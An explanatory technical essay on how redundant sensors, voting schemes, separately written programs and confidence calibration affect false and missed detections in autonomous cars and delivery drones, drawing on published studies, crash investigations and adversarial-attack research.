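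The researchers imitated different sensors by giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, which reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. The images were much simpler than traffic, and the errors were wrong labels rather than phantoms, so 0.60 can't be used as an estimate for a car. The results still show that training two networks separately is not enough to make them independent, probably because some images are hard for any network.

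Real sensors give a similar result for misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset. They checked which detector had found each of 187,544 real objects. Their figures imply that the camera detector missed 53.6 percent and the lidar detector 39.8 percent. If these errors had been independent, 21.3 percent of the objects would have been missed by both detectors, but the actual share was 31.2 percent. The rates are high partly because many objects are far away and because a badly placed box counts as a miss.

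Distance explains only some of the overlap between the two detectors' misses. Within ten metres, 5.2 percent of objects were missed by both detectors, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if their errors were independent. Beyond 50 metres, the figures were 58.3 and 47.9 percent. Both sensors get little data from an object that is small or mostly hidden.

A strict rule that required both sensors to detect an object would also discard more real objects of some types than others. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8 percent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 percent of trucks, so a car following the rule would ignore many cones it had already detected. The study started from real objects, so it did not measure phantoms. Sensors may share phantoms less often than they share misses, since a shadow that causes a false detection in a camera has no effect on radar, but there appears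 to be no count of shared phantoms on a similar scale.

Some faults affect the combined result even when the sensors work on different physical principles. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when, for instance, the sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring distance. They expect this assumption not to hold when software delivers old data, a sensor has shifted on its mounting, or wear and bad weather act together. After such a shift, each sensor may still appear healthy on its own, but the same car shows up in two places. The paper classifies these faults and supplies software for simulating them, but does not measure how many phantoms they cause.

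### Tesla's move to cameras alone

In May 2021 Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America, as Electrek reported. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had argued on Twitter the month before that cameras should be trusted over radar when the two disagreed, because they were much more precise. Tesla argued that conflicting radar readings caused false braking. For example, an echo from a bridge could slow the car even when the cameras showed a clear road. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the camera-only system performed significantly better than the old one.

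Critics objected that Tesla was giving up redundancy. Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors would almost never make the same mistake at once. Leaf Jiang, whose company develops cameras that measure distance by triangulation, warned that inferring distance from images is less reliable than measuring it. Pollefeys's argument holds only if the sensors' errors are nearly independent, and the nuScenes figures contradict that, at least for missed objects.

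Both sides could be right, because the effect of removing radar depends on the rule the old software used to combine the two sensors. If it braked when either sensor reported an obstacle, removing one sensor in the example above would cut false alarms from 1.99 to 1 percent and raise misses from 0.25 to 5 percent. If it braked only when both reported one, removing a sensor would raise false alarms from 0.01 to 1 percent and cut misses from 9.75 to 5 percent. Tesla has not published its rule. The Model X that slowed for a projected figure had radar, so its software apparently did not always require a radar detection before slowing.

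NHTSA said that some behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the switch. This gives the critics some support but does not isolate the cause, because NHTSA did not describe the behaviour and Tesla changed more than the sensors. According to The Driven, the first cars without radar could use Autosteer, the steering assistance, only below 75 miles per hour and with a longer minimum following distance. Tesla promised to restore functions in the following weeks, so the software was changing too.

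Complaints later fell, although Tesla had not put radar back. If false braking also became less common, better camera software can prevent many of the slowdowns.

A better comparison would be between the rates of false braking per mile in Teslas with radar and in camera-only Teslas over the same months. This was possible because Tesla kept radar in the Model S and Model X in North America until mid-February 2022, and at first in cars for other markets, as Motor Authority reported. Differences between models and countries would remain, but publicity and general software changes would matter much less. Tesla should have the records for this comparison but does not appear to have published one.

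### Fused and single-sensor detection compared

Cheng and Cao (2025), in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, compared each sensor alone with the two combined. They put a radar and a camera on a tripod beside a campus street and a busy intersection, both in light rain, and tracked the people and vehicles that passed. Their fusion software kept any object that either sensor reported. The percentages are relative to the number of real objects.

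| Place and type of error | Camera alone | Radar alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus street, false positives | 0.02% | 0.04% | 4.20% |
| Campus street, misses | 5.10% | 29.75% | 0.25% |
| Intersection, false positives | 0.03% | 0.05% | 4.45% |
| Intersection, misses | 6.20% | 31.65% | 0.30% |

Combining the camera and radar nearly eliminated misses. If the two sensors had failed independently, the expected miss rates would have been 1.5 percent on the street and 2 percent at the intersection. The actual rates were lower, perhaps because the sensors tended to fail for different reasons. The camera mostly lost people and cars that were hidden behind others, while the radar had trouble separating objects that were close together.

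The false positives are more surprising because those from the two sensors add up to less than 0.1 percent, so almost all of them must have arisen when the software combined the lists. Cheng and Cao attribute these to imperfect matching. The software could match a camera detection with a radar detection only if their positions were within three metres of each other, and otherwise kept both. If the sensors gave positions four metres apart for the same pedestrian, the combined list could contain two pedestrians. Three metres is almost the width of a lane, so on a real road the duplicate could be in a car's path even if the pedestrian was not.

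Such position errors occur easily. In one example using the usual method of converting image positions to road positions, an error of half a degree in the camera's downward angle shifted an object by 2.7 to 4 metres. Cheng and Cao's software avoids measuring that angle by hand, but the positions it calculated from the camera were still wrong by about 1.5 metres on average, compared with 0.6 metres for the radar. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers used their own earlier fusion method to determine the objects' true positions, but the pattern fits Taş and Stiller's observation that fusion adds false objects more often than it loses real ones.

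A system that requires its sensors to agree has the opposite problem. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) fitted a golf cart with a radar and a camera. Whenever the radar tracked a possible obstacle, the software cut out that part of the camera image and measured what share of its pixels lay on a visible edge. It accepted the obstacle if the share was at least 2.5 percent. The idea is that a person or a car has many more edges than empty road.

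One of the researchers labelled 317 of these image patches by hand. The check rejected 78 of the 158 patches without an obstacle and only one of the 159 with an obstacle. Raising the limit to 8 percent rejected 134 of the empty patches, but also 29 of those with obstacles. A simple camera check can therefore remove about half of the false radar targets while losing almost no real obstacles, but removing most of the rest also loses nearly a fifth of the real ones. The check worked much less well in the evening, when street lights and reflections added edges and only 27 percent of the patches it accepted contained an obstacle.

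The complete system braked in all 33 staged drives with a threat, at 20 to 30 km/h, and in all three staged drives without one. In those three, real objects mostly stood near the cart but outside its path. A check that only confirms an object is present can't correct that kind of false alarm.

Combining two sensors does not guarantee a low false-positive rate under normal conditions either. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested several detectors on KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. Even without any attack, nearly 40 percent of the objects reported by EPNet, which fuses camera and lidar data, did not exist. AVOD, another fusion detector, produced fewer than half as many false positives on the same recordings.

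### Attacks on fused perception

Hallyburton and colleagues then added up to 200 false lidar points to the recordings, enough to make detectors that use only lidar report a car nearby. The attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three of the four fusion detectors they tested this way. The camera image showed no car where the false points were, so the software could discard them. The fourth, EPNet, was vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to its high rate of false positives even without an attack.

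Fusion failed when the researchers put the false points in line with a real car. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so the image of a car 30 metres away is also compatible with lidar points 20 or 40 metres away in the same direction. The software combined the real image with the false points and treated them as one car at the wrong distance. In one example, 20 random points about seven metres behind a real car made a fusion detector report the car there, although 238 genuine points marked its true position.

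This attack worked against all eight detectors in the study, five of which used fusion. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false detection. The researchers simulated millions of combinations, and an attacker on the road would not know which one to choose, so this result is not the success rate of a single attempt. In a physical test, a laser placed false points in line with a parked or moving car, but the lidar and the attacking laser stood still. The test used an older type of lidar, and newer ones that vary the timing of their pulses are much harder to fool.

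The camera worked correctly and provided sound evidence that a car was present. But only the lidar had measured the distance, so it was a mistake to treat the image as confirming it. A radar or a stereo camera could have provided a second distance measurement. Agreement between sensors is therefore strong evidence only for properties that each sensor measures.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the independence assumption more directly by fooling camera and lidar with one object. They started with ordinary shapes such as a traffic cone and simulated what each sensor would receive as they gradually changed the surface, until the detectors no longer recognised the object. Shape affects both the camera image and the laser returns, so a single change could fool both sensors. The fusion software of two open-source driving systems missed the altered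 objects in more than 90 percent of tests on recorded scenes.

The team also printed the objects. In 107 of 108 frames, a real lidar failed to detect one of them, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed the object at 85 to 90 percent of positions. In a driving simulator, a car running one of the two systems hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attack hides real objects rather than creating phantoms, and the researchers needed full knowledge of the detection software to design the shapes. But it shows that sensors working on different physical principles can share a cause of error, because both measure the same object.

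A later paper, *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), describes attacks on camera-lidar detectors that alter only what the camera records, even though lidar normally contributes more to the detectors' accuracy. A network that has learned to combine both inputs may be misled by the image even when the lidar data are correct, so adding a sensor can give an attacker another input to manipulate.

There is less evidence about phantoms that appear in both sensors at once. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar points, and produced phantoms that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They did not try it on a car. Only six of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences that rely on several sensors, often without testing whether the defences would stop the attack in question.

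The most recent comparison suggests that radar protects against camera errors less than one might expect. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five fusion systems. Blurring or distorting the camera image badly reduced accuracy even at moderate strength, while corrupting the radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection. The researchers explain that these systems rely mainly on the detailed camera image and filter the sparse radar points heavily. That makes a radar ghost less likely to become a phantom, but correct radar data may also do little to fix a mistake in the image. The researchers measured overall accuracy, not phantoms, so how often radar would have removed a camera phantom in these systems is still unknown.

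## What backup sensors and voting achieved, in drones and cars

Engineers can keep sensor readings separate rather than fusing them, and make the software act only when enough of them agree. This voting matters most when a single wrong reading could trigger something irreversible, such as a drone switching off its motors in flight because the software has wrongly detected a landing.

### Two drones that shut down in mid-air

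This happened twice on 16 December 2024 at Amazon's drone testing range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that an MK30 delivery drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet. The crashes injured nobody.

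RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record of case WPR25LA063, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The drones measured their altitude with lidar. According to Bloomberg, the NTSB said that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and DroneDJ (2025) adds that the update had increased the sensors' sensitivity. The two accounts are consistent, because a more sensitive lidar picks up more raindrops, which the software might mistake for the ground.

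But it may not have been raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, describes light rain, while FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The RecallCheck copy doesn't settle the matter, because it lists visual flying conditions, which are compatible with light rain, and its probable cause doesn't mention weather. If FLYING is right, it is unclear what caused the lidar error. Amazon later said that dust at its Phoenix-area site could, very rarely, cause inaccurate altitude data.

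The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in at touchdown. Such switches are common in landing gear. A person familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only when two of these three sensors agreed. Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Engineers often remove parts to save cost and weight, and Amazon had also given up its plan to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, but it still has to land at its base.

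Under the reported rule, two open switches would have outvoted the lidar, and the motors should have kept running. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called it irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27.

Her objection has some merit, because switches can jam, and a drone that calculates its altitude as zero may do something else dangerous even with its motors running. But in these crashes, false readings from one kind of sensor were apparently enough to stop the motors, and a two-of-three rule guards against that. Kudrna also said that Amazon had used several sensor inputs to make it impossible for a wrong lidar reading to cause an accident, though she declined to explain how. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)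 approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025.

A second lidar of the same type would have been a poor substitute for the switches. It would have helped if a laser broke or a cable came loose, because such faults rarely affect two units at once. But it would have run the same updated software in the same weather, so it would probably have reported the same false landing. The two crashes show the same problem with whole aircraft. A random fault that struck one flight in 10,000 would have had only a one in 10,000 chance of striking the next flight too. Because this fault was shared, the first crash meant that every MK30 with the update was at risk, but the second crash came only four minutes later.

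Two MK30s also made the opposite error, missing a real obstacle. On 1 October 2025, they hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records. As Amazon's backup against such obstacles, ground crews scanned the area twice a day. That morning they finished at about 6:58, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The next scan was due around midday, so until then the scans could not protect any drone on that route from the crane.

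Drones presumably also swerve or stop for accidental phantoms, but there is little good public evidence of it. FLYING reports that the NTSB did not investigate an MK30 that clipped an internet cable in Texas because the incident was too minor. A drone that avoids a phantom obstacle and lands intact is even less likely to prompt an investigation. The clearest published case is the DJI drone that researchers deliberately stopped with beams of light.

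### A false landing caused by vibration

Boeing's experimental Passenger Air Vehicle, an electric aircraft with eight lift motors, crashed on 4 June 2019 even though it had squat switches. Boeing's subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences was testing it at Manassas, Virginia, with nobody on board. The engineers noticed gaps in the data and abnormal motor speeds and decided to end the flight, so the remote pilot commanded an automatic landing. After a short descent, the motors dropped to idle and the aircraft fell onto the runway.

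The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* explains that the landing software switched to "ground" mode if the squat switches closed or if it detected a sudden jolt, which it recognised by how fast the acceleration changed. During the flight, the airframe began to vibrate at one of its resonant frequencies, at which vibrations build up. The shaking reached the flight controller and briefly exceeded the limit for a jolt, which engineers had based on weaker vibrations measured earlier. The software then slowed the rotors as if the aircraft had landed. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but in this test configuration the software did not use it to detect the ground.

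The switches could not prevent the crash because the jolt signal was enough by itself. If the software had required both signals, or had checked the radar altimeter, it would probably have kept the motors running. The engineers may have chosen to accept either signal to make sure the rotors slowed after a real landing, when spinning rotors can tip the aircraft over or injure someone.

### Either, both, or two of three

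Suppose each sensor falsely signals a landing on one flight in 1,000 and misses a real landing on one flight in 100. If the sensors err independently, the arithmetic used for two sensors on a car gives the first three rows below.

| Rule for switching off the motors | False landings per million flights | Missed landings per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1,999 | 100 |
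| Both of two sensors | 1 | 19,900 |
| Two of three sensors | 3 | 298 |

With three sensors, a wrong majority needs exactly two of them to err, or all three. If each errs with probability q, the total probability is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

For small q, this is close to 3q², so the two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error, which neither two-sensor rule can do.

In landing detection, a false detection is worse than a missed one, the reverse of emergency braking. If the software misses a landing, the rotors keep turning on the ground for longer, but a false detection in the air can destroy the drone and hit someone below. If a false detection is 1,000 times as bad as a missed one, then by the break-even formula the software should keep the motors on until it is more than 99.9 percent sure the drone has landed. At that ratio, the best rule in the table is to require two of three sensors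 to agree. Requiring both of two sensors to agree becomes better only when a false detection is almost 10,000 times as bad as a missed one.

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If a strong vibration made all three falsely signal a landing on one flight in 10,000, the two-of-three rule would produce about 103 false landings per million flights instead of three. The MK27's two switches were of the same kind and formed a majority by themselves, so if something had pushed both in, they could have outvoted a correct lidar reading. A safer rule would require agreement between two different kinds of sensor.

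### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Using different sensors does not protect against a mistake in the program that reads them. Engineers have therefore had several people or teams write the same program separately and combined the programs' outputs by vote, a method called N-version programming. Its benefit depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of whether they do.

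Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results for each case. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. They counted any difference from a thoroughly tested reference program as a failure.

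Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability that no program fails in a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the programs failed independently, two or more would fail together in about 127 cases in a million, based on their measured failure rates, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

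Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of these two cases. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical calculation rather than to the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

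Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom process with a small problem and too little testing, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. Where the critics had published failure rates from their own experiments, their programs had failed more often than Knight and Leveson's.

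They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had followed a method closely related to the one Avizienis favoured, and their programs did not fail independently either. This is the strongest part of the reply because it addresses the demand for a stricter method. But all these experiments used students, so they do not show how professional programmers would have done.

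Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, three programs voting would have failed in only about one case in a million, almost 40 times less often than they did.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the entry test. At least two of those 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. According to Shape of Code, there were between 424 and 426 such cases within each language, so nearly all the inputs that caused shared failures made at least two programs fail in every language. Using different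 languages therefore did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent received.

Three of these programs voting together failed in 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68 percent of all possible trios never failed. Voting can therefore be worthwhile even when the programs' failures are not independent, but engineers have to measure how much it helps. Such measurement is impractical for the most critical systems. The FAA's requirement for critical aircraft systems amounts in practice to no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability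 and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

### A second channel that checks the first

Many backups protect against broken parts, but broken parts cause only a minority of the problems in automated driving. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of test drives in which the automated system disengaged. Faults accounted for 14 percent of the disengagements. Another 69 percent came from design limits that particular circumstances exposed, such as software failing to recognise a partly hidden pedestrian. A backup running the same software would have the same limits.

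One common alternative has a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer is the main driving system. The checker has its own software for detecting objects and tests whether the doer's planned path would lead to a collision. If it predicts one, the fallback takes over and usually just brakes.

This arrangement is much better at catching misses than phantoms. The checker can stop the car if the doer fails to detect a pedestrian, but it will usually let the doer brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, because slowing down creates no collision ahead. The checker can also have a phantom detection of its own and stop the car when the doer was driving correctly.

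Hanselaar and colleagues simulated a phantom detection by a checker at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. They made the second channel detect a pedestrian ahead on a straight road, while the main channel correctly detected nobody. The car with one checker braked at an emergency rate of 8 m/s² and never completed its journey. A car with two checkers, either of which could force it to brake, did the same. A car with no checker would have driven on normally, because only the second channel detected the pedestrian.

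Braking is also a sensible fallback only where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red when their outputs differed. This delays trains, but a train stopped at a red signal is usually safe, unlike a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway.

Two other designs handled the false pedestrian much better, and both completed every journey in this test. One let the main system plan a path through the space that both channels classified as free, and its hardest braking averaged 0.6 m/s². The other was the researchers' own Safety Shell, whose hardest braking averaged 0.2 m/s².

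The Safety Shell uses two or three complete driving systems, each able to continue the journey. It checks each system's planned path against the objects that every system reports. If any check predicts a collision, the software calculates the last moment when emergency braking could still prevent it. The software can switch to another system with a safer path, or wait until shortly before that moment to give a brief phantom time to disappear.

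To decide how early to switch, the researchers compared a comfortable stop with an emergency stop. At speed v, a car that brakes at a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The difference between the two stopping distances, divided by the speed, gives

t = (v/2) × (1/a − 1/aₑ),

where a is the comfortable deceleration and aₑ the emergency one. At 20 metres per second, with values of 3.5 and 8 m/s², t is 1.6 seconds. The software therefore has to switch 1.6 seconds before the last moment for emergency braking if it wants to stop comfortably. In the simulations, it triggered emergency braking only when no acceptable alternative remained and the last moment was at most 0.4 seconds away.

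The Safety Shell's advantage depends on having a safe alternative. Its driving systems can change lanes or choose another route, but with a car alongside and another close behind, braking may still be the best option. *The Safety Shell* assumed accurate predictions of every detected object's movement for up to three seconds, except where the researchers had inserted an error. Real software would give the arbiter more false warnings.

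The Safety Shell was as vulnerable to shared errors as the simpler designs. Every design with a second channel avoided the collision in every run when only the main channel missed a real pedestrian or vehicle. When the second channel missed it too, all the two-channel designs, including the two-channel Safety Shell, crashed every time. The three-channel designs avoided every crash, but only because the researchers had left the third channel free of the error. The simulations cannot show how often three real channels would miss the same pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are.

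*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a checking system that uses a majority vote to reduce both its false alarms and its misses. This system, the safety channel, intervenes only if the comfort channel, which normally drives, has not responded sufficiently. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a slightly more complicated version. The two-of-three arithmetic supports the idea, provided the voting inputs rarely report the same phantom. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) proposes Daruma, a design that switches to a safer channel when channels disagree, instead of stopping the car. All four researchers behind the Safety Shell also worked on Daruma, so Daruma adds little independent support for their approach.

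A checker's false alarms need measuring just as a detector's do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) counts false positives and false negatives in judging when a checker intervenes. This is difficult in a live test, because a successful intervention prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed. Engineers can instead record simulated drives without the checker, then replay them with it switched on. They then know which drives would have ended in a crash and can count how often the checker stopped a car that was in no danger.

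## What uncertainty estimates achieved

A detector's confidence score is already an estimate of uncertainty, and it takes no extra computation. But the software can compare the score with the break-even probability for braking only if the score is well calibrated. Raw scores rarely are, so researchers have developed several ways to correct or supplement them.

### Why 0.95 need not mean 95 percent

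A common training penalty for a real object is −ln s, where s is the network's score for that object. Raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.051 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing scores towards 1 even on images the network already gets right. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores can be just as extreme.

A detector is well calibrated if about 95 percent of its detections with a score near 0.95 are real objects, and the same agreement holds at every other score. To check this, engineers run the detector on labelled images, sort its detections into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that are real. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects:

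| Score | Detections | Average score | Real objects | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share real in bin b − average score in bin b|.

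Here, it equals 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9 percent. Based on the scores, 25 detections in the top bin should be phantoms, but 75 are.

A detector can have a low calibration error and still produce such phantoms. If the same detector also outputs 9,000 boxes with an average score of 0.01, and 90 of them are real, the average score of these boxes equals the fraction that are real. Including them lowers the overall calibration error from 9 to 0.9 percent, but all 75 high-scoring phantoms remain. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) reduces this problem by counting only detections above a threshold and averaging the results for twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

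Calibration error also ignores misses, because it covers only the objects that a detector reports. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, from a widely used family of fast detectors, stayed well calibrated at night, with a calibration error of 1.4 percent compared with 2.1 percent on clear days. But its mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds, fell by 54 percent at night, and the share of buses it found fell from 57 to 17 percent. DETR, which has a different architecture, was poorly calibrated even on clear days, with an error of 44 percent that rose to 58 percent at night.

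### Noisy data and unfamiliar input

A detector can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the scene is unlike anything in its training. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes the first kind, aleatoric uncertainty, as noise that more training data cannot remove. More data can reduce the second kind, epistemic uncertainty. A pedestrian far away in heavy rain may cover only a few blurred pixels, which extra training images will not sharpen. An unusual road sign may be sharp, and the detector would handle it correctly if it had trained on a few hundred like it.

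The difference affects what a car should do, because waiting a few frames often helps against noise but rarely against an unfamiliar structure.

### Rescaling the scores

The cheapest correction leaves the detector alone and changes only its scores. Temperature scaling divides z, the number behind each score, by a constant T:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

Engineers choose the temperature T using labelled images held out of training. With T = 2, a logit z of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. Platt scaling multiplies z by one constant and adds another. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of detections near that score that were real objects, without ever mapping a higher score to a lower result.

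At least when one correction applies to all classes, these rescaling methods cannot move a phantom below a real object that originally scored lower. They therefore separate phantoms from real objects no better than moving the threshold does. They do let engineers choose a threshold that matches the risk they intend to accept, and they take almost no computing time.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested rescaling on two 3D object detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar. They fitted a separate correction for each class of object on ordinary driving data, then measured the calibration error on more data of the same kind and on artificially corrupted versions. They also developed an adjustment for familiarity, which estimates how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correct detections in training and changes the score accordingly.

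| Detector | Correction | Error on ordinary data | Error on corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera | Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar | None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | Isotonic regression | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar | Isotonic regression with familiarity | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Rescaling helped even on corrupted data, but the remaining error was two to four times as large as on ordinary data. The familiarity adjustment added little there, but it helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Isotonic regression cut the error from 10.1 to 5.1 percent, and the adjustment reduced it to 3.6 percent. The adjustment took about nine milliseconds on a data-centre processor, though a simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and was nearly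 as accurate.

Bad weather can also make a corrected probability too low. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that each detection is real from the detector's internal outputs. On ordinary road images, the model's calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog, when it estimated a probability of about 9 percent, 17 percent of the detections were real. A car that relied on those probabilities would ignore more real objects than its designers intended.

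### Ensembles and random dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. If all of them find an object, it is more likely to be real than if only one does. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and comparing the results.

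With either method, the software has to decide which boxes from the different runs belong to the same object and then combine their scores. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest score and multiplies it by the share of runs that found the object. A phantom that scores 0.9 in one run out of five ends up with 0.18, while a real object found in all five runs with a highest score of 0.9 keeps that score. In the paper's own method, which obtains five sets of detections from one network, using the highest score alone raised the calibration error from 11.8 to 13.4 percent, whereas multiplying it by the share of runs lowered the error to 10.4 percent.

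Yang and colleagues also compared an ensemble and dropout on street images:

| Method | Error in clear weather | Error in simulated fog | Time for the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 11.8% | 17.1% | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout, five runs | 10.9% | 14.6% | 18.4 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 9.8% | 12.1% | 53.4 ms |

The ensemble gave the best scores, but it more than doubled the number of parameters to store. A car at 65 miles per hour would travel only about 1.2 metres in the extra 43 milliseconds the ensemble took, though that time was measured on a workstation processor, and a car's computer may be slower. The ensemble gave a better indication of which detections to doubt, but it did little to recover objects hidden by fog. In fog, mean average precision fell from 38.8 to 26.4 for the ensemble and from 37.8 to 26.1 for the single network.

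Beemelmanns and colleagues found no benefit from ensembles or dropout. An ensemble of six raised the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6 to 9.1 percent and lowered its mean average precision from 38.3 to 33.2. Dropout raised the error to 9.5 percent. They attribute these results to the merging step, which combined small objects that stood close together, such as traffic cones and barriers. They tried other ways of merging and other ensemble sizes, but the results stayed close to those of the uncorrected detector. Ensembles can improve calibration, but in a crowded scene they may also lose real objects.

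Neither comparison counted how many phantoms an uncertainty limit would remove. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) comes closer. On 1,484 test images, its measures of uncertainty averaged about 4 to 11 times as high for false positives as for correct detections. These averages are encouraging, but they do not show how much the two groups overlap. If a tenth of the phantoms had as little uncertainty as a typical real car, a limit strict enough to remove them would also remove about half of the real cars.

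### Detectors that predict the spread of each box

Ordinary detectors output one position for each edge of a box. Some newer ones also predict a spread, σ, which is larger when the edge is hard to locate. Training teaches the network to do this with a penalty such as

(x − x̂)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

where x is the true position and x̂ the predicted one. A large σ reduces the penalty for a position error but raises the second term. The penalty is lowest when σ equals the typical size of the error, so the network learns to predict a wide spread for objects it locates badly. The spread comes out of the same run as the box, so it needs little extra computing time.

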